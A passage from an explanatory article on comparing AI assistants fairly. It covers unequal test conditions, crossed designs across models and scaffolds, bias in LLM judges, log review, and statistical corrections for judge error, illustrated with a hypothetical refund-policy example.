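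Published results rarely contain enough information for this check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature was missing from 93.9%. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some evaluators may have recorded settings that they didn't publish, but readers can't use those to check a comparison.

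Reuel and colleagues' tool already flags pairs of reports whose scores for the same model on the same benchmark differ by more than 5%, and it lists the settings that differ. It doesn't account for sampling error, so it can flag a difference that is due to chance. It also compares reports about one model, whereas the shop needs to compare the setups used for two models.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a common file format for such records. The format marks a missing setting as missing instead of assuming a default. As an example of why this matters, the paper cites LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU because different software ran the test.

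A record can still be wrong about what happened. For instance, the record of Epoch AI's gpt-oss tests would have looked correct even though the reasoning setting never reached the model. When Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests, they found that one model family's official answers on one test were all empty and had scored zero, while their own run produced real answers. Comparing the records exposed the problem but couldn't always reveal the cause.

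A record that gives only a scaffold's name can also hide differences in test conditions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one official scaffold for tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, loads worked examples that overlap with the test questions. Hashing every file the scaffold loads would at least reveal that one candidate had an extra file, though somebody would still have to open it to see what it contained.

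### Running both candidates under both conditions

If the evaluator wants to know how much a difference matters, the clearest method is a crossed design, which tests every candidate under every condition. Suppose the shop scores both assistants out of 100, with and without the policy:

| | Without the policy | With the policy | Gain from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 78 | 18 |
| B | 58 | 77 | 19 |
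| A's lead | 2 | 1 | |

The shop mistakenly compares B's score of 77 with the policy to A's score of 60 without it, so B appears to lead by 17 points. Under equal conditions, A leads by 2 points without the policy and by 1 point with it. The policy adds 18 points to A's score and 19 to B's, which accounts for all of B's apparent lead.

A's lead doesn't prove that it is the better assistant. If each score is the percentage of 100 questions answered correctly, the lead has a sampling error of 6 or 7 points. The shop would need about 4,600 questions to show that a 2-point lead wasn't due to chance, or fewer if both assistants tend to fail the same questions. The sensible conclusion is that the scores depend heavily on the policy and hardly at all on the choice of assistant.

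A pairwise judge can make six comparisons among the four sets of answers. Two compare A with B under equal conditions, two show the policy's effect by comparing each assistant's answers with and without it, and two compare A with B under unequal conditions. The shop can skip the last two.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger version with three models and three scaffolds, on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two runs of each. Each figure is the percentage of tasks solved.

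| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. Each model came first in one of the columns. The researchers made nine comparisons of how two models rank under two scaffolds and counted six reversals, but three of those depend on a lead of half a point, or one solved task in 200 attempts. The large effect of the scaffold is much better supported than the reversals.

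How much a crossed design adds depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, with higher scores meaning more agreement. The score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577). Testing with one scaffold may be enough on some benchmarks but badly misleading on others, and the evaluator can't know which without trying a second scaffold.

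Testing every model with every scaffold can take little effort. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* tested each of three models with each of four scaffolds by changing one option in the command. But with only 15 tasks per combination, even the 27-point difference between GPT-4o's best and worst scaffolds wasn't statistically significant.

Sometimes the evaluator can't run every combination. If the shop has already tested A without the policy and B with it, it needs only one more run for a fair comparison. That run should match the conditions customers will encounter, which here means testing A with the policy. If a full run costs too much, the shop can compare the two systems on a random sample of the questions and accept a larger margin of error.

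If the shop had only three of the four scores, it could estimate the fourth by assuming that the policy helps both assistants equally. A gained 18 points with the policy, so B's estimated score without it is 77 − 18 = 59, close to the true 58. The estimate can be much less accurate when the gains differ. In Kumar and colleagues' test of source material, supplying the text raised Llama's score by 61 points and Haiku's by 50, so the same method would have put Haiku's score without the text 11 points too low.

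If the shop can't rerun either assistant, it should narrow its claim to "B with the policy did better than A without it", which is true but isn't enough to decide which assistant to buy.

### What the judge should see

The evaluator should remove the candidates' names from the answers and any prompts or logs the judge will read. This prevents the names from affecting the verdict, but a judge may still favour a familiar style, as most judges did when names were hidden in the tests described earlier.

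Evaluators can also control for formatting by converting all answers to plain text before judging, unless formatting is part of the claim. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average. A system prompt that asks one candidate for plain text could therefore make that candidate lose many comparisons.

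Soumik found almost no position bias in these judges (0.04 or less), but measured it with pairs of identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. Other studies found larger effects, so judging both orders is still worthwhile. Combining both orders with step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. These methods do not correct for an advantage that stays with one candidate when the order is swapped.

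The judge should see the test conditions if they were the same for both candidates. For example, if both had the same policy and 30-word limit, the judge can use the policy to check facts and won't mark down a short answer that followed the limit. If the conditions differ, seeing them could bias the verdict, so the evaluator can leave them out of the main comparison and ask about them in a separate session: "Here are both setups. Does any difference give one candidate an advantage?" If the judge reports an advantage, the evaluator should rerun the test rather than let the judge adjust the score.

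The judge's setup should also be the same for every candidate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average scores by up to 0.93 points on a 7-point scale. An evaluator who scores system A in March and system B in June may be using two different judges without knowing it, so the records should include the judge's model, prompt and scale.

Evaluators need to check the candidates as well as the judge. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's advice to test whether a judge gives stable scores, compare it with human experts, and use more than one model. All three checks concern the judge, so none would have revealed that only B had the refund policy.

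### Reading the logs afterwards

Evaluators can use logs to check what a candidate used, because a setup record lists only what it was supposed to have. Logs are often too long for people to read in full, so a model can search them first. In Luo and colleagues' tests, logs helped the judge, but the judge still made too many mistakes to work without human checks.

A checklist for unequal conditions could include whether a candidate opened a file that the other didn't have, whether any tool call failed, and whether the candidate ran out of time or tokens. The AI judge should quote the log line behind each problem it flags so that a person can check it quickly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, advise evaluators to develop such a checklist by reading example logs, then test it against human labels on logs that they didn't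 use to write it. They also warn that an agent's instructions may be split among the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider. If a log omits the system prompt, the evaluator could miss a difference in instructions.

Kirgis and colleagues tried log reading on the airline version of tau-bench. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had models judge whether the official grading was right, and checked each suspect task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had faults, such as an expected answer that broke the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the share of tasks an agent could solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. These faults affected every agent, so the example shows that log reading can find serious problems, but not that it can find unequal conditions.

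People also need to check some of the logs for which the model raised no alarm. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), reviewers confirmed 87% of 49 alarms on one benchmark and all 31 on another. They didn't measure how many problems the model had missed, because finding those in long logs is much harder. A model that raises few but accurate alarms would score well on this measure even if it missed most problems.

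Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is far easier than carrying out the original task, and costs less than more test runs. They are replying to the objection that using an AI model to check an AI evaluation only moves the problem, since somebody then has to check the checker. Their reply is convincing for a question like "Did B open the refund policy?" but less so for "Did B have an unfair advantage?", so the checklist should stick to facts.

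Finally, the evaluator should publish the setups, and the logs where privacy allows, so that readers can find differences the evaluator missed or run a missing combination themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse, and they warn that this lack of detail often makes later correction impossible.

### What statistics can repair

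Statistics can repair some faults after the test, including a judge that makes different mistakes with different candidates. Suppose the judge marks each answer as a success or a failure. Let α be a candidate's true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected score is:

score = h × α + f × (1 − α)

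Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The expected scores are still 46% and 60%. This happens if h and f are 76% and 16% for one system, and 90% and 30% for the other. If people label a sample of each system's outputs, the evaluator can estimate h and f separately and recover the true rate:

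α = (score − f) / (h − f)

Both systems then come out at 50%. The correction works because the human labels add information that the judge's scores don't contain.

Averaging several judges' scores won't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for long answers. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate such biases from true quality without using labels. It treats the scores as the result of hidden factors, one for quality and others for shared biases, and estimates these factors from how the judges' scores vary together. The version for numerical scores normally assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality. Across 12 public datasets, *CARE* reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges' scores.

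CARE could help the shop if its judges all overrated long answers, but it couldn't remove the effect of the refund policy. The policy made B's answers better, so every competent judge would notice the improvement and CARE would correctly count it as quality. Even a perfect estimate of each answer's quality would leave B ahead.

No other adjustment to the original scores can separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the assistant. Each score can be written as a starting level, plus m if the answer comes from B, plus d if the assistant had the policy. B always had the policy and A never did, so the original scores determine only the sum, m + d = 17. The crossed design gives m = −2 and d = 19 if A's score without the policy is the starting level. But the original scores are equally consistent with m = 17 and d = 0, which would mean that B is much better than A and the policy is useless.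 Adding more questions or judges would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but it still wouldn't be possible to work out m and d separately.

Evaluators can adjust for an advantage that is present on only some of the questions. Suppose a fault had given B the policy on a random half of them. The shop could estimate d by comparing B's scores on the two halves, then compare A and B on the questions where neither had the policy. If B had the policy mainly on easy questions instead, the estimate of d would be too high. A never had the policy, so its scores on the same two sets would help show whether one set was easier.
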